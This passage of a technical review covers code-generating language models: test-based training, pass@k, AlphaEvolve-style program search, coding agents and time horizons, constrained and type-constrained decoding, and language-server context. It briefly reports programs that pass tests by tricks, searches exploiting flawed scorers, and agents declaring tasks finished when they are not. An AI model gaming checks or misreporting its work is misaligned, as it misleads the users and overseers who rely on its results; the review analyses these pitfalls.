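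If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training therefore needs a great many tasks that come with tests and that the model can solve only some of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers.

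The reward depends only on the tests, so a program that passes them with a trick gets the same reward as a correct one. Using a model to judge the code does not solve this problem. The evaluator in *The Verification Horizon* often read the code without running anything, and when it did write tests, they were often too simple or too few to expose real bugs.

### Sampling many programs and choosing one

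Because a model picks each token with some randomness, the same prompt can produce many different programs. The temperature setting controls how much they vary. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks its most probable tokens, which suits a single attempt. A higher temperature makes the samples differ more, which raises the chance that at least one is right. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts.

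AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, took this method to an extreme in 2022. A contest problem comes with a few example tests, and the contest judges a submission on further, hidden tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how the system chose at most 10 submissions from a huge number of samples:

1. Run every sample on the example tests and discard those that fail. This removed about 99% of them, but for many problems it still left tens of thousands.
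2. Use a second model to write new test inputs, without the correct outputs.
3. Run the remaining programs on these inputs and group together those that behave alike.
4. Submit one program from each group, starting with the largest.

The grouping works without known answers because correct programs tend to produce the same outputs, while incorrect ones can differ in many ways. It fails when many samples share a mistake. For example, if a request to remove duplicates is ambiguous, the largest group will follow the model's most frequent interpretation, which may not be what the user meant.

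According to *Programming Is Hard* (2022), a paper on AI and programming education, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54% of more than 5,000 contestants, about the middle of the field.

### What pass@k measures

The usual measure for repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. In practice "correct" means that the sample passes the benchmark's tests. Simply drawing k samples per problem and checking whether any passes gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

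pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. Suppose 3 of 10 samples are correct and k is 2. There are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs, and C(7, 2) = 21 of them contain no correct sample. So pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The benchmark's score is the average over all its problems.

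Chen and colleagues show that computing 1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51 from the success rate of 0.3 gives a biased estimate. The formula allows the same sample to be drawn twice, which makes success look less likely than it is.

The formula also assumes that the n samples are independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that set n to the number of test cases for one submission. A program that passes 9 of 10 tests is one failed attempt, but these evaluations would give it a high score.

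A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the correct sample. With 100 samples per problem, the better Codex model produced at least one passing program for 77.5% of the problems, but Chen and colleagues had to run the benchmark's own tests to find it. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, the success rate was 44.5%, so this method missed an available passing program for 33% of the problems. Ranking by total log-probability could do slightly worse than a random choice, perhaps because each extra token lowers the total, which favors short programs.

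The selector also has to be more accurate when correct samples are rarer. One of the HumanEval problems, decoding a simple cipher, had a success rate of 0.005 per sample. With 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one success is over 99%, but only about five of the programs would be correct. If a set of tests accepted every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong programs would pass along with the five correct ones, so only about a third of the passing programs would be correct.

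Contest problems, formal specifications and slow reference programs all provide a way to select among generated programs. An editor that suggests the next few lines usually has no tests for them and can show the programmer only one suggestion, so the success rate of a single sample matters more here than pass@100.

### Evolutionary program search

Independent sampling discards programs that almost work. If a scorer can measure how good a program is, not just whether it passes, the next attempt can start from the best program so far. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied this idea by using a language model to change the programs, and AlphaEvolve extended it in 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems.

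| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Yes |
| Number of scores it can optimize | One | Several |

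An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a complete but possibly crude program with the changeable parts marked, and a scoring function. The system then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a parent program from the pool, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put their code and scores into a prompt.
3. Have a language model write a change to the parent, as blocks of old code and their replacements.
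4. Apply the change and run the scorer on the new program.
5. Add the program and its score to the pool.

If the system always picked the top scorer as parent, the pool would soon fill with near copies of one program. AlphaEvolve therefore also preserves variety, using ideas from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each of several types, and the other divides the pool into "islands" that develop separately and occasionally exchange programs. To save computation, the scorer can run easy tests first and the more demanding ones only on programs that do well.

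Evolutionary search can also produce a program that itself searches for the solution. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, mostly in this way. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to a language model could thus start a fast search through millions of candidates.

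AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices with real or complex entries using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels handles the 4-by-4 case with 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 existed before AlphaEvolve, but they do not work when the entries are themselves matrices, so nobody can use them repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

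The saving adds up when the method is used repeatedly. The number of multiplications for N-by-N matrices grows as N to the power log₄ 48, or about 2.792 according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), compared with about 2.807 for Strassen's method. For matrices with about a million rows and columns, that is 19% fewer multiplications. The method may not be 19% faster on a real computer, because additions and memory access also take time.

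AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by improving a program that searches for such methods, rather than by writing the method directly. It started with a standard numerical program and made 15 changes to it, including new ways of adding randomness and of pushing values towards whole numbers.

Several 2026 systems alter the loop. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent runs its own experiments on a candidate before submitting it for a score, whereas earlier systems normally produced each candidate with a single model request. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) uses a single Python script that keeps only the current best program instead of a pool and makes one model call per step. The script broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings of circles, at a cost of $28. For this kind of problem, an elaborate pool seems to matter less than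 a good starting program and a reliable scorer.

### Why the scorer must be exact

An evolutionary search selects programs with high scores, including those the scorer has overrated by mistake. If the scorer overrates one program in 10,000, a single sample will almost never be overrated. But a search that generates 10,000 programs has a 63% chance of producing at least one overrated program, assuming the samples are independent. If it does, it will then use that program as a parent for many more.

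In the matrix problem, a small inaccuracy could spoil the result. A method with 48 multiplications corresponds to writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of 48 simple terms. A numerical search produces values such as 0.4998, so the sum may be very close to the table without equaling it. For some tables, sums with too few terms can come arbitrarily close but never be exact. A scorer that accepted a small error might therefore reward a method that does not exist. Novikov and colleagues had the scorer round every value to the nearest whole or half number before checking the result.

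Georgiev and colleagues saw the search exploit approximate scorers. Some problems require a function that is never negative, but a scorer can test only finitely many points, and a candidate can be negative between them. A finite problem is easier to score properly. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) looks for tables of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible but without certain patterns, and a scorer can check every place where a pattern could occur.

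A scorer that omits a condition can mislead the search as much as one that relies on a rough approximation. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is limited. The scorer did not check that programs stayed within the limit, and the search found one that did nothing and still scored well. The researchers added a size check and repeated the tests. They later discarded another program that had scored well because of a similar gap.

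Even a precise scorer can measure the wrong thing. In a task from *AgentDiscover* (2026), a program had to recover a clean signal from a noisy one, and the score rewarded smoothness. The true signal scored only 0.727 because it had some natural oscillation, so an overly smooth output could score higher. Running the scorer on a known correct answer before the search starts is an easy way to catch such errors.

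Reports of the effort involved vary widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Both can be true if a first scorer is quick to write but people discover its gaps only when the search exploits them.

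### The coding agent

Most programming tasks have no score to climb. The usual tool for them in late 2026 is a coding agent, which is a language model connected to software that can carry out its requests. The user describes a task, and the loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes a request to search the repository, open a file, change some lines or run a command.
2. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context.
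3. The model writes its next request in light of that result.
4. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time or cost.

To fix a sorting function that returns its results backwards, an agent might search for the function's name, open the file, run the tests, change `>=` to `<=` and run the tests again. It can read compiler errors as well as test failures. The agent gathers context from the repository as it works and can correct earlier mistakes, but the model decides when to stop and may report that the work is finished when it isn't.

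METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task such agents can handle. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to the agent's results, which can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls with length. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs. An 80% horizon is much shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter of h.

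*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks of that length. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

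The same multiple of task length can represent different amounts of progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

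Agents do less well on the work that people actually give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios compare projections with real work, so if the projections are too high, the ratios overstate any disagreement with METR's actual measurements.

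The tasks probably explain much of the difference. METR's software tasks mostly have results that a program can check, like the tasks used in reinforcement learning. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A team choosing work for an agent should therefore consider both how long the task would take a person and how well the team can check the result.

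## Restricting a model to code that parses and type-checks as it writes

Constrained decoding rules out invalid code while the model is generating it, whereas a coding agent that reads compiler errors responds after the faulty code is written. Without changing the model's weights, it blocks any token that would make a valid program impossible, so the model has to choose a different one.

### Prefix languages and the decoding loop

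Let L be the set of valid programs, for example all programs that parse, or all that also type-check. A partial program is acceptable if some further text would turn it into a member of L. The set of acceptable partial programs is the prefix language of L:

Lᵖ = { s : there is a text s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }

If L contains the comparison `x <= ys[0]`, then `x <=` is in Lᵖ. The string `x <= )` is not, because no text added after it can make it valid.

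The decoding loop in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) starts with a text s that is empty or contains only the function's signature:

1. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next.
2. The decoder samples a token t.
3. If t is the end marker and s is in L, the decoder returns s. If t is any other token and s followed by t is in Lᵖ, the decoder adds t to s and goes back to step 1.
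4. Otherwise, the decoder sets the probability of t to zero, rescales the other probabilities so that they sum to 1, and goes back to step 2.

Step 4 does not require running the model again. The decoder always has a valid choice, because s is always in Lᵖ and the vocabulary contains all common single characters. When the loop ends normally, its result is in L, but this is not guaranteed if the run reaches a time or length limit first.

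An ordinary parser or type checker can't do the test in step 3, because it checks whether s itself is in L, and most partial programs are not. A parser would reject `x <=` because the right-hand side is missing. Some type errors also disappear when more code is added. In an example from *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a type checker might reject `1 + myString` for adding text to a number, but `1 + myString.length` is valid. A decoder that ran a normal type checker after every token would therefore block valid code.

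### Matching tokens to grammar symbols

The prefix test is fairly easy for a grammar in principle, since a parser that reads from left to right can determine which grammar symbols may come next. It is harder to apply to a language model because the model's tokens don't match the grammar's symbols one to one. A single token, such as `]):`, can contain three symbols, and one symbol can take several tokens.

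*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the expression `(bvand s t)`, from a language for operations on bits. Suppose the model has written the tokens `(`, `b` and `v`. The parser has registered only the parenthesis, because `bv` is not yet a complete symbol. The lexer, which groups characters into symbols, has narrowed the options to `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`, so the next token can be `a`, `l` or `o`, but not `x`. The decoder has to combine the parser's state with the lexer's.

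Before sampling each token, most grammar-based decoders build a mask that marks every token in the vocabulary as allowed or blocked. A simple implementation is slow because a vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that earlier methods needed either more than a second per token or more than 30 minutes of preparation. Its method shortens the preparation by ignoring sequences of grammar symbols that no token can produce. According to *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024), a decoder that badly handles the mismatch between tokens and grammar symbols can also make the model's answers much less accurate.

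*XGrammar* (2024) describes a widely used engine that checks many tokens in advance, because their validity depends only on the current position in the grammar. The validity of other tokens depends on the wider context. For example, `))` is valid only if at least two parentheses are open. The engine checks these tokens during generation, while the graphics processor runs the model.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) removes the dependence on vocabulary size. It combines the conditions for all tokens into one classifier, which examines the parser's stack (its record of unfinished constructs) once per step. For complex programming languages, the method computed masks up to 700 times faster than earlier engines, and overall generation was nearly as fast as without constraints.

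### Type-constrained decoding

Enforcing valid syntax prevents only a small share of compile errors. In the TypeScript code that Mündler and colleagues collected from open models, 94% of compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. These engines use context-free grammars, which cannot in general express type rules. For instance, whether a program may use the name `num` at a given point depends on declarations elsewhere.

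In their main example, a model is writing a function that tests whether a text represents an integer:

```
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The variable `num` is a number, but `parseInt` requires a string (a piece of text) as its first argument. The table shows five ways to continue.

| Continuation | Syntax check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Blocks | Blocks | The parenthesis is still open |
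| `ber` | Allows | Blocks | There is no variable called `number` |
| `()` | Allows | Blocks | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Allows | Blocks | `parseInt` needs a string |
| `.toString()` | Allows | Allows | It turns the number into a string |

CodeLlama 34B, a 2023 model, chose `, 10)` when only syntax constrained it, and the program did not compile.

To block that choice, the decoder must determine whether anything written after `num` could produce a string. This is a version of type inhabitation, the problem of deciding whether an expression of a given type exists. Mündler and colleagues solve it by searching a graph whose nodes are types. An edge connects one type to another if an operation on a value of the first gives a value of the second. The search in this example takes two steps:

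1. From number, the member `.toString` leads to the type of functions that take no arguments and return a string.
2. Calling such a function leads to string, which is the goal.

The decoder therefore lets the model continue with `.toString` but blocks a comma or closing parenthesis directly after `num`. With these constraints, CodeLlama wrote `.toString()`.

If a variable's name may be unfinished, the search has several starting points. For example, if the program has declared a number `x` and a string `xy`, the expression could still be either type after the model writes `x`.

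Some graphs are infinite. Every TypeScript function has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the original function, so the search could build ever more complex function types. The decoder skips most types that are more complex than the start or goal type so that the search ends. The search is therefore sound but incomplete. It never approves a partial expression that has no well-typed completion, but it may block one that does.

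The decoder also tracks the declared variables and the function's return type. In one test, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a loop that returns a number's largest divisor, but the function didn't return a value if the loop found none. The decoder would not let the function end there, and the model added `return 1`.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short programming problems. When the models wrote functions from descriptions, type constraints reduced compile errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Perfect syntax constraints would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.8%.

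The number of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms when the models wrote new functions or translated Python ones. Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six, raised its success rate on new HumanEval functions from 79.6% to 81.8%. The average gain was 37% when the models repaired programs that had failed to compile, a task they had done poorly without constraints.

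The median time per problem rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The decoder usually had to check only one token per step, since even the smallest model's first choice was valid 99.4% of the time. Computing a mask for the whole vocabulary instead made every problem exceed the five-minute limit.

Many of the remaining compile errors came from runs that never finished. In one, CodeLlama began to write `.sort` after a number, which has no such member. The decoder blocked it, and the model instead wrote `.toString` and kept chaining string operations without finishing.

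### Constraints on what a program means

The decoder of Mündler and colleagues enforces the type rules of one language and works directly on the text. Nagy and colleagues built ChopChop, a general framework in which the user supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, functions that take a set of syntax trees and remove those that break some rule.

Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd integers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. ChopChop then proceeds as follows:

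1. It lists the possible readings of the last symbol. The 2 may be complete, or it may be the start of a longer number.
2. For each reading, it represents the set of all syntax trees that some completion could produce. The set is infinite, but its description is finite because it can refer to itself. For example, a sum is either a number or a sum plus a number.
3. One pruner removes trees that contain an even number, and another removes those with an odd total.
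4. If any tree remains, the partial program is acceptable.

If the model's next token is `+`, the 2 before it is complete and even, so no valid tree remains and ChopChop blocks the token. ChopChop allows the token `2` because the text could still become `1+221`.

No algorithm can answer the question in step 4 for every possible rule, so a pruner may have to approximate. ChopChop's type pruner for TypeScript keeps every well-typed program but sometimes keeps ill-typed ones too. It is complete but unsound, the reverse of the type search described above. A final check of the finished program catches the errors the pruner misses, so the output is still well typed. However, the model may lose time extending a partial program that has no well-typed completion.

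Pruners can also require the output to be equivalent to a reference program. ChopChop applies rewrite rules, such as replacing a + b with b + a, to build a compact store of equivalent expressions, and blocks any text that cannot lead to one of them. Nagy and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to restructure ten small programs, at five temperatures each. With a prompt that asked for clearly marked code, 26 of the 150 runs succeeded without constraints, 39 with a grammar and 124 with the equivalence check. The grammar helped little, partly because the test language allows a row of names as a function call, so an English sentence could pass as a program.

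They also ran 72 TypeScript tasks, for a total of 1,080 runs, and counted how many programs compiled.

| Method | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|
| No constraints | 781 |
| ChopChop, grammar only | 651 |
| ChopChop, grammar and types | 932 |
| Type constraints of Mündler and colleagues | 1,035 |

The grammar made the problem worse because it covered only a small part of TypeScript and blocked valid code outside that part. The older tool supports more of the language. ChopChop usually added 50 to 230 milliseconds per token, on hardware where the largest of the three models took 81 milliseconds to produce a token without constraints.

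Sets of syntax trees are a poor way to track the values of variables, since each possible value needs its own symbol. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, therefore translate the partial program into logical constraints and pass them to a solver. One of their examples is this line of C:

```
int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
```

The line type-checks, but `malloc` returns a null pointer if no memory is available, and `num` may be zero. The decoder allows such a use of `x` and `num` only if it can show that neither problem can occur. When the solver cannot decide, the decoder can block the token or continue and check again later.

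### How masking distorts the model's choices

Even a mask that blocks exactly the right tokens changes how often the model produces each valid program. Suppose that, without the mask, a model starts 90% of its programs with A and 10% with B. Only a tenth of the programs it starts with A are valid, but all of those it starts with B are. The mask allows both A and B because either can lead to a valid program, so the model still starts with A 90% of the time.

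Now suppose the model writes freely and we discard the invalid programs. Valid programs that begin with A make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of everything it writes, and those that begin with B make up 0.1. The correct share of valid programs that begin with A is therefore 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47%.

*Correct* here means that valid programs keep their relative probabilities. As *AdapTrack* (2025) puts the goal formally, a valid program that is twice as likely as another without constraints should still be twice as likely with them. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general formula. Let h(s) be the probability that the model, writing freely after s, ends up with a valid program. The correct probability of the next token v is then

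p(v | s, valid) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s)

In the example, h is 0.19 at the start, 0.1 after A and 1 after B, so the probability of A becomes 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.47. A mask depends only on whether h(sv) is zero.

The distortion can push a model into text that it would hardly ever write. The model starts in a familiar way, but then the mask blocks the natural continuation and leaves only improbable tokens. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) links this to output that repeats endlessly, which is more common with smaller models.

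### Restoring the right probabilities

Discarding invalid programs after generation gives exactly the right distribution. It takes about five attempts per valid program in the example, but could take thousands if valid programs are rare. Computing h exactly is also impractical, because it requires summing over all possible continuations.

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates h from earlier samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that every allowed token will lead to a valid program, so at first it behaves like ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability the masks removed and lowers its estimates for the tokens that led there. In the example, most continuations of A are invalid, so the estimate of h after A would fall from 1 towards 0.1 as ASAp drew more samples that begin with A.

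The estimates can take many samples to become accurate. Özgü and colleagues tested ASAp on 14 small grammars with Mistral-7B, an older model. ASAp took 16.6 seconds per output on average, compared with 3.0 for masking. With 100 samples per grammar, ASAp's distribution was still further from the correct one than masking's on 11 of the 14 grammars. On a full SQL grammar, a single sample took about 84 minutes.

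The SHIM system learns to estimate h in advance. The model first writes 1,000 outputs without constraints, and SHIM trains a small predictor on which were valid. The predictor uses the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. A simple version came closer to the correct distribution than masking did on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also slightly faster, probably because it avoided some of the long outputs that masking forces. Results on four SQL queries were mixed.

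Sequential Monte Carlo uses a group of partial programs instead of a learned estimate. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for language models, at a cost similar to that of beam search, an older method that also develops several texts in parallel. In the example, 100 partial programs would develop like this:

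1. About 90 begin with A and 10 with B.
2. At the next token, the mask removes 90% of the probability after A and none after B. Each A program gets a weight of 0.1 and each B program a weight of 1.
3. The total weights are 9 for A and 10 for B. The algorithm draws a new group of 100 in proportion to these weights, copying some programs and dropping others. About 47 of them begin with A.

The group of partial programs has to be large enough to include the less likely options. With only five, there is a 59% chance that none begins with B. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from grammar to conditions on meaning.

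A remedy that takes less compute is to let the model write a draft without constraints, then generate the final answer under constraints with the draft in its context. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at one step as log(1/α), where α is the total probability of all valid tokens. This is 3.3 bits when α is 0.1 and 0.15 bits when α is 0.9. A draft can raise α because it already contains the content, and the model mainly has to put it into the required form.

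### Whether type constraints lead to more correct programs

All of these remedies assume that the constrainer, the program that decides which tokens to block, has the right definition of a valid program. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, June 2026) examines what happens when it doesn't. The researchers ran each HumanEval problem ten times with the type constrainer and six models from the 2025 study, and found that the models usually wrote more correct programs without constraints. The table gives the results at temperature 0.1.

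| Model | Correct, constrained | Correct, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained | Compiles, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.0% | 35.7% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 58.4% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 67.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0% | 74.8% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 46.5% | 50.3% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 72.3% | 82.3% | 90.9% | 98.1% |

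The main reason is that the constrainer supports only part of TypeScript. Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without constraints. The constrainer rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

One of these programs counts palindromes. It calls a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defines it further down, which TypeScript allows. The constrainer does not support such forward references, so it blocks the name partway through. The model has already written `is`, which it completes to `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The result compiles but gives wrong answers. In other runs, the same substitution sent the model into a loop. About 3.5% of Qwen's constrained runs reached the time or length limit, while none of its unconstrained runs did.

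The two studies reached different conclusions largely because they used the constrainer differently. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program. Mündler and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect of a constrainer that supports all of TypeScript, so they kept every unconstrained program that compiled and generated a new one under constraints only when compilation failed. Their constrainer therefore never changed a program like the palindrome counter, and it could hardly lower the score, since a program that doesn't compile is already wrong.

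The 2025 result therefore supports using type constraints as a fallback after a failed compilation, and the 2026 result is evidence against leaving an incomplete constrainer on all the time. Even the fallback's benefit is somewhat uncertain, because a second attempt without constraints might also have compiled. The repair task is a better comparison because both methods started from a failed program and the compiler's error message. In that task, Gemma 2 2B left compile errors in 194 of 292 HumanEval programs without constraints, and in 103 with type constraints as a fallback.

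Biagiola and colleagues also tried training the models to write code that the constrainer accepts. Qwen's constrained success rate on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, but it still scored 82.0% without constraints.

To see what a complete constrainer can do, they switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format, and enforced only its syntax. They then made the constrainer incomplete by forbidding one optional feature at a time. The table shows how often the output matched the reference answer exactly.

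| Constraint | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete TOML syntax | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete constrainer helped the smallest model a great deal but didn't help the largest. Forbidding comments made no difference, while forbidding the space before the equals sign ruined the largest model's results, with 86.5% of its runs timing out. The model could still have expressed every answer, because the space doesn't affect a file's meaning. A constrainer's gaps therefore do the most harm when they block something the model habitually writes. Developers can look for such gaps beforehand by running the constrainer on compilable programs that the model wrote without constraints.

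### Current models and practical use

Neither study tested a leading current model. Syntax constraints probably help less as models improve, since Qwen3-Coder-Next made syntax errors in only 0.2% of cases, apart from timeouts. Type constraints will probably also help less in popular languages, where a coding agent can also run the compiler and fix the errors it reports. Independent tests on closed models are difficult because their providers don't release the full token probabilities that the decoding loop needs, as Mündler and colleagues noted in 2025.

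Constraints are still clearly useful for languages and libraries that are rare in training data. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied references to things that do not exist, such as an undeclared variable or a missing database column. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, for code in TileLang, a language for programming graphics processors. Without constraints, the model wrote `T.Buffer` instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor` in every sample. `T.Buffer` comes from a related language, so more knowledge of similar languages may not prevent this kind of mistake.

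The decoder updates the grammar during generation. When the model declares a variable, the decoder adds its name to the names that later code can use. For SQL, the allowed names come from the database's tables and columns. In one case, a fixed grammar allowed 32,451 tokens at the start of a name, while the updated grammar allowed only those that could begin a declared name of the right kind. On SQL tasks, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%. Generation was 17.3% slower on average than without constraints. The method guarantees that every name it controls exists, but the model can still use the wrong one.

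The most common use is to enforce a data format. When an agent sends a request to open a file or run a command, the receiving software requires an exact structure. XGrammar is available in vLLM and SGLang, two popular systems for running open models. *XGrammar-2* (2026) adapts it to agents, whose permitted formats change as they work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes an option, introduced with GPT-5, that lets developers supply a context-free grammar for a tool's input, such as a database query.

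These systems can constrain only part of what the model writes. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* explains how to leave the model unconstrained until it produces a chosen trigger, such as the opening of a tool call, and apply the grammar only from there, so the model can reason in ordinary language before it has to follow the format.

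## Giving the model information from compilers and static analysis

A compiler can help a model without blocking any tokens. Before the model writes code, software can add the relevant types and definitions to the prompt. Afterwards, it can send the model the compiler's error messages and ask the model to fix the errors. Both methods use ordinary text, so they also work with closed models.

### Before generation: types and definitions at the cursor

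An editor usually gets language-specific information from a language server, a program that analyses the project and answers queries such as where the code defines a name, what type an expression has and which members may follow a dot. The queries have a standard format, the Language Server Protocol, so one editor or agent can work with many languages. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026) counts 302 servers on the protocol's official website.

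Ordinary compilers often can't analyse unfinished code. Hazel, a research language, avoids this with typed holes, which are placeholders for missing code of a known type. It puts them in gaps and around errors so that it can still analyse the rest of the program.

Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*, used Hazel to supply context to GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 had to write the function `update` for a painting app, with the type `(Model, Action) -> Model`. The language server gathered the context as follows:

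1. It looked up the definitions of `Model` and `Action`. A `Model` consists of a grid, the selected emoji and a list of available ones. An `Action` is one of five things the user can do, such as stamping an emoji on a cell.
2. It followed the names in those definitions, such as `Grid`, until only basic types remained.
3. It searched for existing functions that produce these types and added their headers, such as `updateGrid: (Grid, Row, Col, Emoji) -> Grid`.

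Without this context, GPT-4 invented plausible actions, such as `Undo`, that the app did not have. The full experiment used five small apps, with 20 attempts per app for each kind of context. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

| Context given to GPT-4 | Hazel | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Function header and a one-line comment | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus snippets found by similarity search | 10% | 15% |
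| The same, plus type definitions | 12% | 53% |
| The same, plus types and function headers | 48% | 73% |
| The same, plus all the app's other code | 54% | 70% |
| Types, headers and up to two rounds of error messages | 76% | 80% |

Similarity search did badly partly because it kept retrieving a snippet from a to-do app that also used the names `Model` and `Action`. A language server identifies which definition applies at the cursor.

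Current agents can look up definitions themselves, often with grep, a tool that lists every line containing a given text. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared grep with a language server in a small study of three Claude models. To find the file responsible for a reported bug, Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens with the server and Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Only the weaker Haiku 4.5 used fewer. The bug reports usually named the relevant function, so a text search was enough.

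The server was more useful for listing all the calls to a function. Every call Opus listed using the server was real, compared with 76% using grep, which also matches comments and unrelated functions of the same name. With either tool, Opus missed about a third of the real calls.

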